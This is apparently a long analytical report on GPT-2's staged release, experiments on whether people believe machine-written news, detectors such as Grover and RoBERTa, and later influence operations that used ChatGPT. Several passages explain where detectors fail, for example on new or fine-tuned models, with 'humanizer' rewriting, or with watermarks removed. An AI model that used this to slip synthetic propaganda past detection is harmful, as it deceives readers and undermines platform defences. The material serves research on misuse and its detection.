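- Scalability: OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement in detail, which is slow. One alternative is to vet an organisation once and then give it several models on the same terms, much as some institutions handle genetic data.
- Security: every additional partner makes a leak or a theft more likely.
- Fairness: private sharing can favour well-connected institutions over researchers who lack the computing power to train such a model themselves, and it can create conflicts of interest when the developer has a commercial stake.

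The remedies conflict. Adding partners makes sharing fairer but less secure, and a standard agreement strict enough to satisfy the developer (one with unlimited liability, for instance) will exclude many of the partners that fairer sharing is meant to include. OpenAI's four partnerships kept the model secure, but they did not test sharing on the scale that a platform-wide defence would need.

The wider discussion moved to the Partnership on AI, which held a dinner on publication norms with OpenAI soon after the February announcement and began a joint project with it in June 2019. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the result of that project, came out almost two years later and makes six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more in their papers, including possible harmful consequences, and make it normal to discuss such consequences. Research leaders should review the consequences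 earlier in a project and commend staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider possible harmful consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns.

This is sensible advice about how to write and judge papers, but OpenAI could not have used it to decide whether to withhold GPT-2, for how long, or whom to share it with. Following the white paper was also voluntary. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. He found some minor successes in changing how the field shares its work, but slow progress overall and resistance from researchers. He traced much of the difficulty to the way AI research rewards publication. Researchers build their careers on conference papers, and colleagues expect the code to come with them. Once a paper is out,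 its authors can demand a citation but have no right to decide how anyone uses the work.

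## What the GPT-2 delay revealed, and what came after

During the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI and its partners watched for misuse and measured how readily people believed the model's articles and how well software could detect them. Propagandists have since adopted much better language models, so we can now compare what OpenAI feared in 2019 with what happened.

### Whether readers believed GPT-2

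Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran the Cornell project, imagined a propagandist who writes the opening of a false story and has the model write the rest. Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of their article in Foreign Affairs, describes their test. They took a New York Times report on a cargo ship seized from North Korea, gave its first two paragraphs to the public version of GPT-2, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. In an online survey, 500 people read the real opening followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the original article.

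Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% in one of the groups that read a GPT-2 version and 58% for the least credible version. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible GPT-2 version was statistically indistinguishable from that. OpenAI cited the 72% figure in August as a reason for caution.

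The result depends on how Kreps and McCain hand-picked the texts. They discarded 17 of their 20 because the public model could not write coherently every time, and they argued that a real propagandist would do the same. That is a fair model for a small operation with an editor, but a poor one for a program that posts thousands of articles unread. The readers had also just read two paragraphs of genuine reporting, which probably made them trust what followed more. One of the three texts they kept named a congressman as chairman of a committee that does not exist.

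*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final technical report on the release, gives results for the other sizes. Readers found hand-picked articles from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million-parameter and full models, the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real articles.

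Kreps and McCain then tested stories without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, starting from the first sentence of the Times article, and a script removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on a scale of 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

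| Model | Mean credibility (1–10) | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The first gain was statistically significant and the second was not, although Kreps and McCain expected it to become so with more readers. The full model's advantage was mostly in its best stories. Nineteen readers gave its stories a perfect score on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. That advantage would help a propagandist who selects the best output more than one who publishes everything.

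The readers' comments help explain why the scores were so close. Larger models made fewer factual errors, but accuracy affected people's judgement less than whether the story sounded plausible. Many readers explained the errors away, though one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

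OpenAI treated the small gain from the 774-million-parameter model to the full model as a reason to publish the full model in November. That inference is reasonable, but in the same results the larger gain came with the 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI had released that model two months before October 2019, the date on Kreps and McCain's automated study.

People can also believe a story without changing their views. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, published the Cornell work in a political science journal with an additional experiment on immigration. Brundage worked for OpenAI, and the company had given the other two early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement. The three researchers had GPT-2 continue stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press, and added a disclaimer to some of the synthetic versions.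 They reported that people trusted the stories that suited their politics, but that the stories did not change attitudes to immigration.

Readers soon became almost unable to recognise synthetic news. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI researchers asked people to judge whether a person or a model had written news articles of about 200 words. They were right 86% of the time about a control model's articles but only 52% of the time about GPT-3's, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Detecting synthetic news from its text would therefore require software.

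### Detecting GPT-2's output

Detection depends on how the generator chooses its words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. In plain sampling, any word can be picked, so an odd one appears now and then. Top-k sampling limits the choice to the *k* most likely words, for example the top 40. Nucleus sampling limits it to the smallest group of words whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 90%, so the group is small when the next word is obvious and larger when many words would fit. Both limits make the text more coherent, but they also leave a statistical trace because unlikely words become rarer than they are in human writing.

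OpenAI's simplest detector counted words and pairs of adjacent words and learned which counts were typical of GPT-2. Half of the texts in each test were genuine, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | Text to recognise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Plain sampling, 124-million model | 88% |
| Word counts | Plain sampling, full model | 74% |
| Word counts | Top-40 sampling, 124-million model | 97% |
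| Word counts | Top-40 sampling, full model | 93% |
| GPT-2 itself, without further training | Top-40 sampling | 83–85% |
| GPT-2 itself, without further training | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews | 76% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Full model | About 95% |

The word-counting detector got worse as the generator got bigger. It did better on top-40 samples, even though a study that Solaiman and colleagues cite found that top-k text was the hardest for people to recognise. GPT-2 could also be used as a detector, based on the probability it assigned to a text, but it did worse than the word counts. Its accuracy on the Amazon reviews shows how well this method works when an attacker fine-tunes the generator and the defender keeps using the original model.

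The most accurate detector used RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, which OpenAI fine-tuned on real and synthetic writing. Its accuracy passed 90% only when a text reached around 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

OpenAI also tested whether a detector trained on one GPT-2 model worked on another. A detector trained on plain samples from the smallest model was 99.2% accurate on that model's text. It was 85% accurate on the full model's plain samples and 50.2% accurate on its top-40 samples, about the same as guessing. A detector trained on nucleus samples from the full model did much better, with 94.4% to 97.1% accuracy across every model size and sampling method.

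This result matters for staged release by size, because a detector built from the small model would have failed when the large one came out. OpenAI's publication in May of sample texts from the withheld models was therefore necessary, at least for preparing detectors. Other developers who release in stages can do the same at little risk, since publishing samples doesn't give anyone a model that can generate new propaganda.

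Fine-tuning was harder to prepare for, because an attacker can choose the training text. The Middlebury partners fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (anarchist, Marxist-Leninist, Islamist and far-right) and found that each version quickly picked up the vocabulary of its ideology. The fake-news detector Grover missed most of the output, though the sample was small.

### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

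OpenAI's detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid-90s, but OpenAI judged that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. That gap matters a great deal when synthetic articles are rare.

Take a platform that receives a million articles, of which 1% are synthetic, and assume that the detector is equally accurate on synthetic and genuine ones. With 95% accuracy it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic articles. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 genuine articles, which is 49,500. Only 9,500 of its 59,000 flags are correct, or about 16%. In general, if *p* is the share of articles that are synthetic and *a* is the accuracy, then

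share of flags that are correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

| Accuracy | Synthetic articles caught | Genuine articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

A platform that removed every article flagged by a detector with 95% accuracy would delete five genuine articles for each fake. OpenAI's tests did not show this problem because half of their articles were synthetic, and at that proportion 95% of the flags would be correct.

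Equal accuracy on both kinds of text is a simplification, because a platform can raise the score at which its detector flags an article, missing more fakes but producing fewer false positives. The Middlebury researchers thought this could still be useful, because Grover almost never mislabelled human writing even when it missed nearly all the fine-tuned text. Suppose a detector catches only 2% of synthetic articles but wrongly flags one genuine article in 10,000. It would flag about 20 of the 1,000 synthetic articles posted by a propaganda network, but usually none of 1,000 genuine articles published by a newspaper. Judging accounts or networks thus avoids much of the base-rate problem of judging single articles.

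Solaiman and colleagues also expected platforms to keep relying on signals outside the text, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an IP address. They mention GLTR, a tool that shows how predictable each word of a text is. It raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting synthetic text from 54% to 72%.

### Looking for misuse in 2019

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little skill, who might be ideologically motivated or merely curious. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build a product, such as a spam tool. The top tier was advanced persistent threats, a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

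OpenAI's staff watched public websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no working code and only a few explicit plans. The people discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning, and their interest had faded by mid-May. OpenAI thought the press coverage in February had prompted the discussion, which would make it a small example of an attention hazard.

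This method works for amateurs because they talk in public, but state-sponsored groups do not. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that these groups' actions are "notoriously difficult to monitor". They knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but not what those governments had done with them. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to this tier and left it to governments and specialist companies. It concluded that staged release would mainly affect the lower two tiers.

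So OpenAI had good evidence about the people it could delay but hardly any about those most capable of running a large campaign. It correctly predicted how less capable groups would catch up. Getting consistent, convincing text out of GPT-2 still took a lot of human supervision, but Solaiman and colleagues expected someone to build an easy-to-use public service for generating text at scale, much as an app had made face-swapping easy.

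### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could study it closely because they could identify the date it switched to a language model. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word from other sites, mostly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. They carelessly published some of the model's notes to them, including one saying that an article had a cynical tone about the US government and NATO, as instructed.

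Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. It also covered a wider mix of topics, with more about guns, crime and foreign news. The operators used the model to score source articles on whether they were worth rewriting.

To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the argument. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

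The timing is suggestive, but the evidence comes from one website, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation in the same month. Output had also dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so they compared the later period with the busier one before the drop.

The case supports part of OpenAI's worry, since a propagandist did use a language model to publish more without losing readers' trust. But the model's articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look like a newspaper. The stories that mattered were a dozen or so carefully crafted fabrications, such as a claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that claim on social media. Before September 2023 the site had filled its pages by copying, at almost no cost, so the model gave its operators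 original wording and a choice of slant as well as greater volume.

For DC Weekly at least, it probably made no difference whether OpenAI released GPT-2 in February or November 2019. The site had been publishing in its current form since June 2021, when anyone could download the full GPT-2, and its operators kept copying for two more years. They changed their methods when a much better model was available as a hosted service, which is supposed to let the developer block misuse.

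*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 to produce almost 1,000 items a week at its height. DC Weekly averaged roughly 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the agency also ran fake personas and wrote comments, but one website could now fill a substantial news page every day with rewritten material.

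### Whether generated propaganda persuades

Kreps and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's stories did not change readers' minds has not held up as a general rule. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real foreign propaganda with GPT-3 articles on the same themes in a preregistered experiment. The GPT-3 articles made American readers much more likely to agree with the propaganda's claims. When a fluent English speaker improved the prompts or picked the best results, the articles were in some conditions as persuasive as the originals.

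These findings are probably compatible. Goldstein and colleagues, like Wack and colleagues, asked whether people agreed with the specific claim of an article they had just read. The Cornell experiment asked about immigration, and most Americans already had an opinion on that. It is much easier to persuade people that a particular event happened in a distant war than to change their views on immigration, and neither kind of survey measures what they still believe a month later. GPT-3 also wrote much better than GPT-2. The later experiments do establish that a model can match the propagandists' own work, which was only a fear in 2019.

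A large volume of generated news may do harm that surveys of readers can't detect. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, simulated a news recommendation system and added about 56,000 generated articles. Real news generally ranked above fake news at first, but it lost that lead as generated articles entered the system, and fake news sometimes ranked higher. The simulation used celebrity gossip and the records of 5,000 Twitter users, so it is weak evidence about how a large platform would behave. Hu and colleagues also cite a report of a gang that used language models to produce 28,000 fake news items, which received 2.7 billion views. That would be by far the largest audience for generated text in this evidence, though it counts views, not people who believed what they read.

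### What AI companies saw in their own logs

Unlike GPT-2, which users downloaded, ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company can see what people ask it and now catches some of the state-linked users it could not observe in 2019. Since early 2024 OpenAI has published reports on the operations it has shut down. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including suspected influence operations linked to Russia and Iran. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, from which OpenAI learned of an effort it called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

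Most operators have used the models for more routine work than writing fake news. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) pointed out that generative AI removes the language mistakes that used to give foreign campaigns away. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to produce material about American arguments over AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows that they also had it write code to automate logins, format spreadsheets and polish reports on their own work.

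In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting a fake Israeli think tank. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the think tank's website were copies of work by real academics. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the site and to remove wording that might reveal them as Russian speakers, but hardly anyone read the posts.

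A larger case followed in October. Russian operators had set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' original research. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and fake material was a minority of the workload. In those reports they claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a Polish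 member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated this campaign five on a six-level scale of impact, its highest rating for any operation so far. But the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, so their accounts of success are unreliable. In the same report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to polish and pitch nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines. About a dozen real outlets published or syndicated them. OpenAI found that campaigns seemed to reach more people by placing stories in established outlets than by relying on fake social media accounts.

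This fits Delip Rao's objection of February 2019 that writing quality rarely limits fake news. The operators in these cases lacked an audience, and the most successful campaigns got one by borrowing the reputation of a school, a newspaper or a think tank. A language model made each of these deceptions less work, and in the Iranian case it wrote much of the text, but people still arranged them.

This evidence is limited because a company can report only the misuse it notices on its own service. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work, and no company has logs for a model that runs on an operator's own computer. A careful group would generate its articles on such a model and use ChatGPT only for harmless-looking tasks, or not at all. Some operators in the reports complained to a chatbot about their bosses'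 reporting requirements, and they are probably not the most skilled. The reports may therefore describe careless operators better than competent ones, much as forum monitoring described amateurs in 2019.

### Text detection in 2026

Software now recognises fully synthetic text far better than OpenAI's detectors did. In *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues compared commercial detectors with general-purpose models given only a simple written instruction to judge a document. On 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully synthetic texts. Of 9,687 genuine English texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

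OpenAI had asked for this false-positive rate, one in 10,000, in 2019. In the example of a million articles, a detector this good would catch 9,700 of the 10,000 synthetic ones and wrongly flag about 100 genuine ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. Two of the paper's authors work for companies with a stake in the result, Pangram's maker and Google DeepMind. But the general models in the comparison compete with Pangram, and other researchers have also found very low false-positive rates for Pangram.

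The best general models now match purpose-built detectors, whereas in 2019 GPT-2, used without extra training, did worse than a method that counted words. They also cost less, at $27 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol against $376 for Pangram, according to Desai and colleagues. In a smaller sample, the accuracy of general models at telling who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best model with public weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%. A newsroom or platform that can pay for a leading model therefore no longer needs a private copy of a generator to recognise fully synthetic text.

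Detector companies advertise even higher figures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% accuracy for an earlier Pangram version and 99.39% to 99.76% for its rival GPTZero. It also lists guarantees from sellers of "humanizers", programs that rewrite synthetic text to evade detectors. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors, scoring Pangram 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897, and found that Originality.ai was more likely to flag human writing.

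Small tests can make a detector look safer than it is. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of genuine writing would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. At that rate, around three in five flags in the million-article example would be wrong.

Text that people and models write together is much harder to classify. Claude Fable 5.2 identified 96.5% of fully synthetic texts in the smaller sample, but only 81% of texts in which a model had rewritten or polished a person's work. Some of the misses are understandable, since the lightest edits changed about 2% of the words. It is less clear how a detector should label such a text. GPTZero and Pangram both have a "mixed" label, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate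 on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when mixed and low-confidence results were counted as AI.

Detectors also still have the weakness that OpenAI found in 2019, when those trained on small models failed on large ones. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. They also tested four free detectors, including OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, which missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

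A detector trained on the model it had to recognise caught a median of 99.9% of that model's rewrites. One trained only on the same company's earlier models usually caught more than 85%, but it caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Those two models differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. An earlier version of Pangram than the one Desai and colleagues tested also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, though it flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

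Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly all the AI-written text but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all the models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno concluded that institutions should retest detectors with every new release.

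The study's most useful result for staged release is the difference between 3.8% and nearly 100%, which measures how much worse a detector performs when a model comes out before the detector's maker has seen its text. A developer could prevent most of that loss by giving detector makers a few thousand samples before release. The problem is most serious for open-weight models like Muse-Glimmer, because their developers cannot withdraw them while detectors catch up. Some developers also hide a watermark in their generators' output so that detectors don't have to rely on style, but people who run a model from its weights can leave the watermark out.

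Even a perfect detector would show only whether text was synthetic, whereas OpenAI's concern in 2019, when almost any synthetic article in circulation was suspicious, was deception. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024, and at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published that year. Some of that use breaks rules. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. But most of the authors were presumably not trying to deceive anyone about the facts. And a detector would correctly classify the copied papers on the fake Israeli think tank's website as human writing, along with the reports that unwitting researchers wrote for the Russian front in Latin America.

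## Grover: releasing a fake-news generator to help detect its output

In June 2019, a month after OpenAI released the second of its four GPT-2 models, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and can also learn to detect them. They claimed that the best detector of a generator's articles is the generator itself. If so, defenders needed a strong generator of their own to prepare properly, but OpenAI was withholding its larger models to give others time to prepare.

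### How Grover writes an article

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) treats fake news as a contest between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary generates stories meant to spread widely or persuade people, and to look real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier has to tell real stories from fake ones, and can learn from unlimited real articles but only a few from each adversary. Platforms face a similar problem, since they can study everything a blocked account has posted but have little to go on when a new account appears.

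GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, which gives a propagandist little control. Grover was trained on news articles divided into the website's domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. The team randomly split these parts into two groups, sometimes leaving some out, and trained the model to predict one group from the other. Grover can therefore write any part from the others the user supplies. Given the New York Times' domain, a date and a headline linking vaccines to autism, it writes the article in the newspaper's style. It can then invent the authors and replace the headline with one that fits the text better.

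Grover otherwise has the same design as GPT-2, and its three versions have 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained the largest, Grover-Mega, for two weeks on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. They set aside articles from April 2019, after the training data ended, for testing.

To test how convincing Grover's articles were, Zellers and colleagues collected 100 real news articles and 100 pieces from known propaganda sites, and had Grover write its own version of each from the same headline and other details. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each article. They rated Grover's news below the real news, but its propaganda as more trustworthy than the human-written originals (2.42 vs. 2.19 out of 3, a statistically significant difference).

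The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, and the team acknowledged that this question emphasises style. Grover had learned to write from thousands of news sites, so it probably made crude propaganda sound more professional. The experiment did not test whether anyone believed the claims. Grover also followed the headline, date and author less closely than the human propagandists did (2.64 against 2.85), a drawback for anyone with a particular message to spread.

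### Turning the generator into a detector

To make a detector, the team added a small layer to Grover that labels an article as human or machine. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 genuine articles and 5,000 written by Grover, then tested it on 8,000 others, half of them synthetic. They compared it with GPT-2, with Google's BERT, which analyses text but is not designed to write it, and with FastText, a much simpler program that looks at short sequences of words. For each pairing of generator and detector, they reported the result for the sampling setting at which the detector had performed worst in a preliminary test.

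| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on Grover 1.5 billion | Accuracy on Grover 355 million | Accuracy on Grover 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

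In its summary, the team compares 92% accuracy for Grover with 73% for the best existing detectors, which score slightly lower in the final results. But Grover-Mega is more than four times the size of any of the other detectors. At about the same size, Grover beats GPT-2 by 9 percentage points and BERT by 11, so more than half of the gap comes from size. The team had also adapted BERT to news, but not GPT-2.

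The smallest Grover was only 71.3% accurate at detecting fake news from the largest, while guessing would give 50%. This result doesn't support Zellers and colleagues' claim that Grover detects fake news effectively even when the generator is much larger. On a platform where 1% of articles are synthetic, only about one in 40 flagged articles would be synthetic at 71.3% accuracy, and about one in ten at 91.6%.

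The team explained Grover's advantage by the traces that generation leaves. In training, a language model always continues human writing, but when it writes an article it continues its own. Small oddities add up, so its text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Nucleus sampling reduces the drift by excluding unlikely words, but this leaves a gap where those words should be. If the generator chooses only from the top 96% of probability, a human article of *n* words has a chance of roughly

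0.96<sup>*n*</sup>

of staying within the same limit. That is under 2% for 100 words and practically zero for 500. A detector can exploit the gap only if it can tell which words the generator would have excluded, and that depends on the generator's own probabilities. Zellers and colleagues suggested that this is why BERT did worse. Detection was hardest when the limit was between 94% and 98%, where neither trace is strong.

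This explanation implies that a defender benefits from having the attacker's weights. The detector in the experiment started from a copy of Grover saved shortly before the generator finished training, so its initial weights were nearly the same as the generator's.

The team also tested a defender with very few of the attacker's articles. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from Grover-Mega did little better than guessing, but adding thousands from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%. This supports staged release by size, because a small public model can partly prepare defenders for a larger one. The support is only partial, because some of OpenAI's detectors transferred badly from its smallest model to its largest.

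Grover also recognised articles from the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, although it had not trained on any. In a similar test in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), Grover was 90% accurate. It caught 98% of GPT-2's texts, but if half the texts in the test were synthetic, those figures imply that it also wrongly flagged nearly one in five genuine ones. The genuine texts came from a general collection of web pages, while Grover had trained on news.

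### The release

The team published its code and the two smaller models in June. Researchers had to apply for Grover-Mega, and the team checked each applicant. More than 30 research teams received the weights, while OpenAI had four partners for GPT-2.

Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, gave three reasons for the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the danger was limited for now because neither Grover nor GPT-2 could write news as well as a person, long articles gave detectors plenty of text to analyse, and propaganda has to keep to a particular message, so an adversary would still need a lot of human labour.

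His next reason was that Grover was cheap to replicate. Grover-Mega had cost about $35,000, with $10,000 spent on collecting data and $25,000 on computing. A serious adversary could afford a much larger model and would have little use for Grover's weights.

Zellers argued that researchers need Grover's weights, both to study possible attacks and to fine-tune the model into a detector. He considered letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights, but thought this would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of research on defences.

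The argument about danger is hard to reconcile with the team's paper, which called the threats "real and dangerous" and had just shown that Grover could make propaganda more credible. The argument about cost is right about governments, but $35,000 would deter most of the amateurs whom OpenAI expected its staged release to delay. The cost argument also weakens the case for Grover as a defence, because Grover did worst against adversaries with larger models. The argument about research is the strongest, but it supports giving the weights to researchers, which the team was already doing, more than giving them to everyone. Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI agreed that releasing large generators had benefits for defence, but pointed out that it also enables misuse and that defences can fail.

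Zellers was dissatisfied with his team's vetting. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and the team had written the rules "in a completely unilateral way", so the next group with a large generator might choose different ones. In The Gradient he suggested that researchers could study a smaller version of a risky model when its makers submit a paper, and that reviewers could then vote on whether to release the weights. The Partnership on AI later made a milder recommendation on peer review.

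The vetting lasted a little over three months. On 17 September 2019 the team announced on GitHub that anyone could download Grover-Mega without filling in the form. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Grover*, a copy of the project's documentation, they did this because several months had passed, other large language models had become public, and they thought the model was of little use to anyone outside the field, especially as there was an online demo. They still required an application for the training data. The full GPT-2 came out seven weeks after the announcement.

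### Is a generator its own best detector?

OpenAI's results contradicted the claim within months. Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa models of similar size to recognise GPT-2's output, and RoBERTa was consistently more accurate, even though it is not a generator. They suggested that RoBERTa benefits from using the words on both sides of each word, whereas GPT-2 uses only the words before it.

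BERT also reads in both directions, yet it was worse than Grover at detecting Grover's text. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020) point out in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* that Zellers and colleagues never checked whether BERT was best at recognising text that BERT had written. Without that test, it is hard to say whether Grover won because it was the generator or because of some other similarity between the detector and the generator. By 2020, according to Jawahar and colleagues, RoBERTa detectors also led on tweets, product reviews and news from several generators. So the claim that a generator is the best detector of its own text does not hold as a general rule, though Grover may well have been the best detector of Grover among the models its makers tried.

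This matters for release policy because a defender can train RoBERTa on the generator's texts without having its weights, though it may need a great many texts. Jawahar and colleagues found that, to reach 90% accuracy, RoBERTa needed 15,000 GPT-2 product reviews generated with top-k sampling, 50,000 with nucleus sampling or 200,000 with plain sampling, plus an equal number of human reviews in each case. OpenAI's May 2019 samples were on this scale, so a developer can supply enough texts while withholding the model.

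Independent tests also found that Grover did worse on text unlike its training data. It missed most of the extremist text that Middlebury researchers generated with fine-tuned GPT-2 models. The researchers concluded that such detectors often learn the quirks of one generator, and that catching fake extremist text in real time was still unrealistic. They also noted that Grover improves quickly after training on even a small amount of a new generator's output, though defenders would first have to collect that output.

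However, Grover can sometimes detect text from fine-tuned models. Solaiman and colleagues mention a study in which it detected fake Amazon reviews with 97% accuracy, although the reviews came from a fine-tuned version of the smallest GPT-2, whose output may have been easier to recognise.

In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu, Le and colleagues tested detectors on articles that eight generators had written from the headlines of about 1,000 real news stories. Jawahar and colleagues report that Grover's detector did poorly on the other generators' text. Uchendu and colleagues had to use a public version trained on only 5,000 examples, because Grover's team had not published a better one trained on 100,000. Their test may therefore underestimate Grover, but it shows how well the version available to outside defenders worked.

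### Synthetic text and false text

Schuster and colleagues raised the more basic objection that even a perfect detector of machine-written text cannot show whether the text is true, and that honest people use language models too.

They tested this with Grover-Mega as the detector. They had Grover answer questions about CNN articles in a single sentence, added each answer to its article, and had people check whether it was true. The detector had to distinguish the true answers, which a responsible journalist would keep, from the false ones, which a propagandist would keep. It was 71% accurate, but only 62% on short answers, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. A volunteer with no outside sources did about as well as the detector, and another who could look up the facts did clearly better, though one person in each role is a very small sample.

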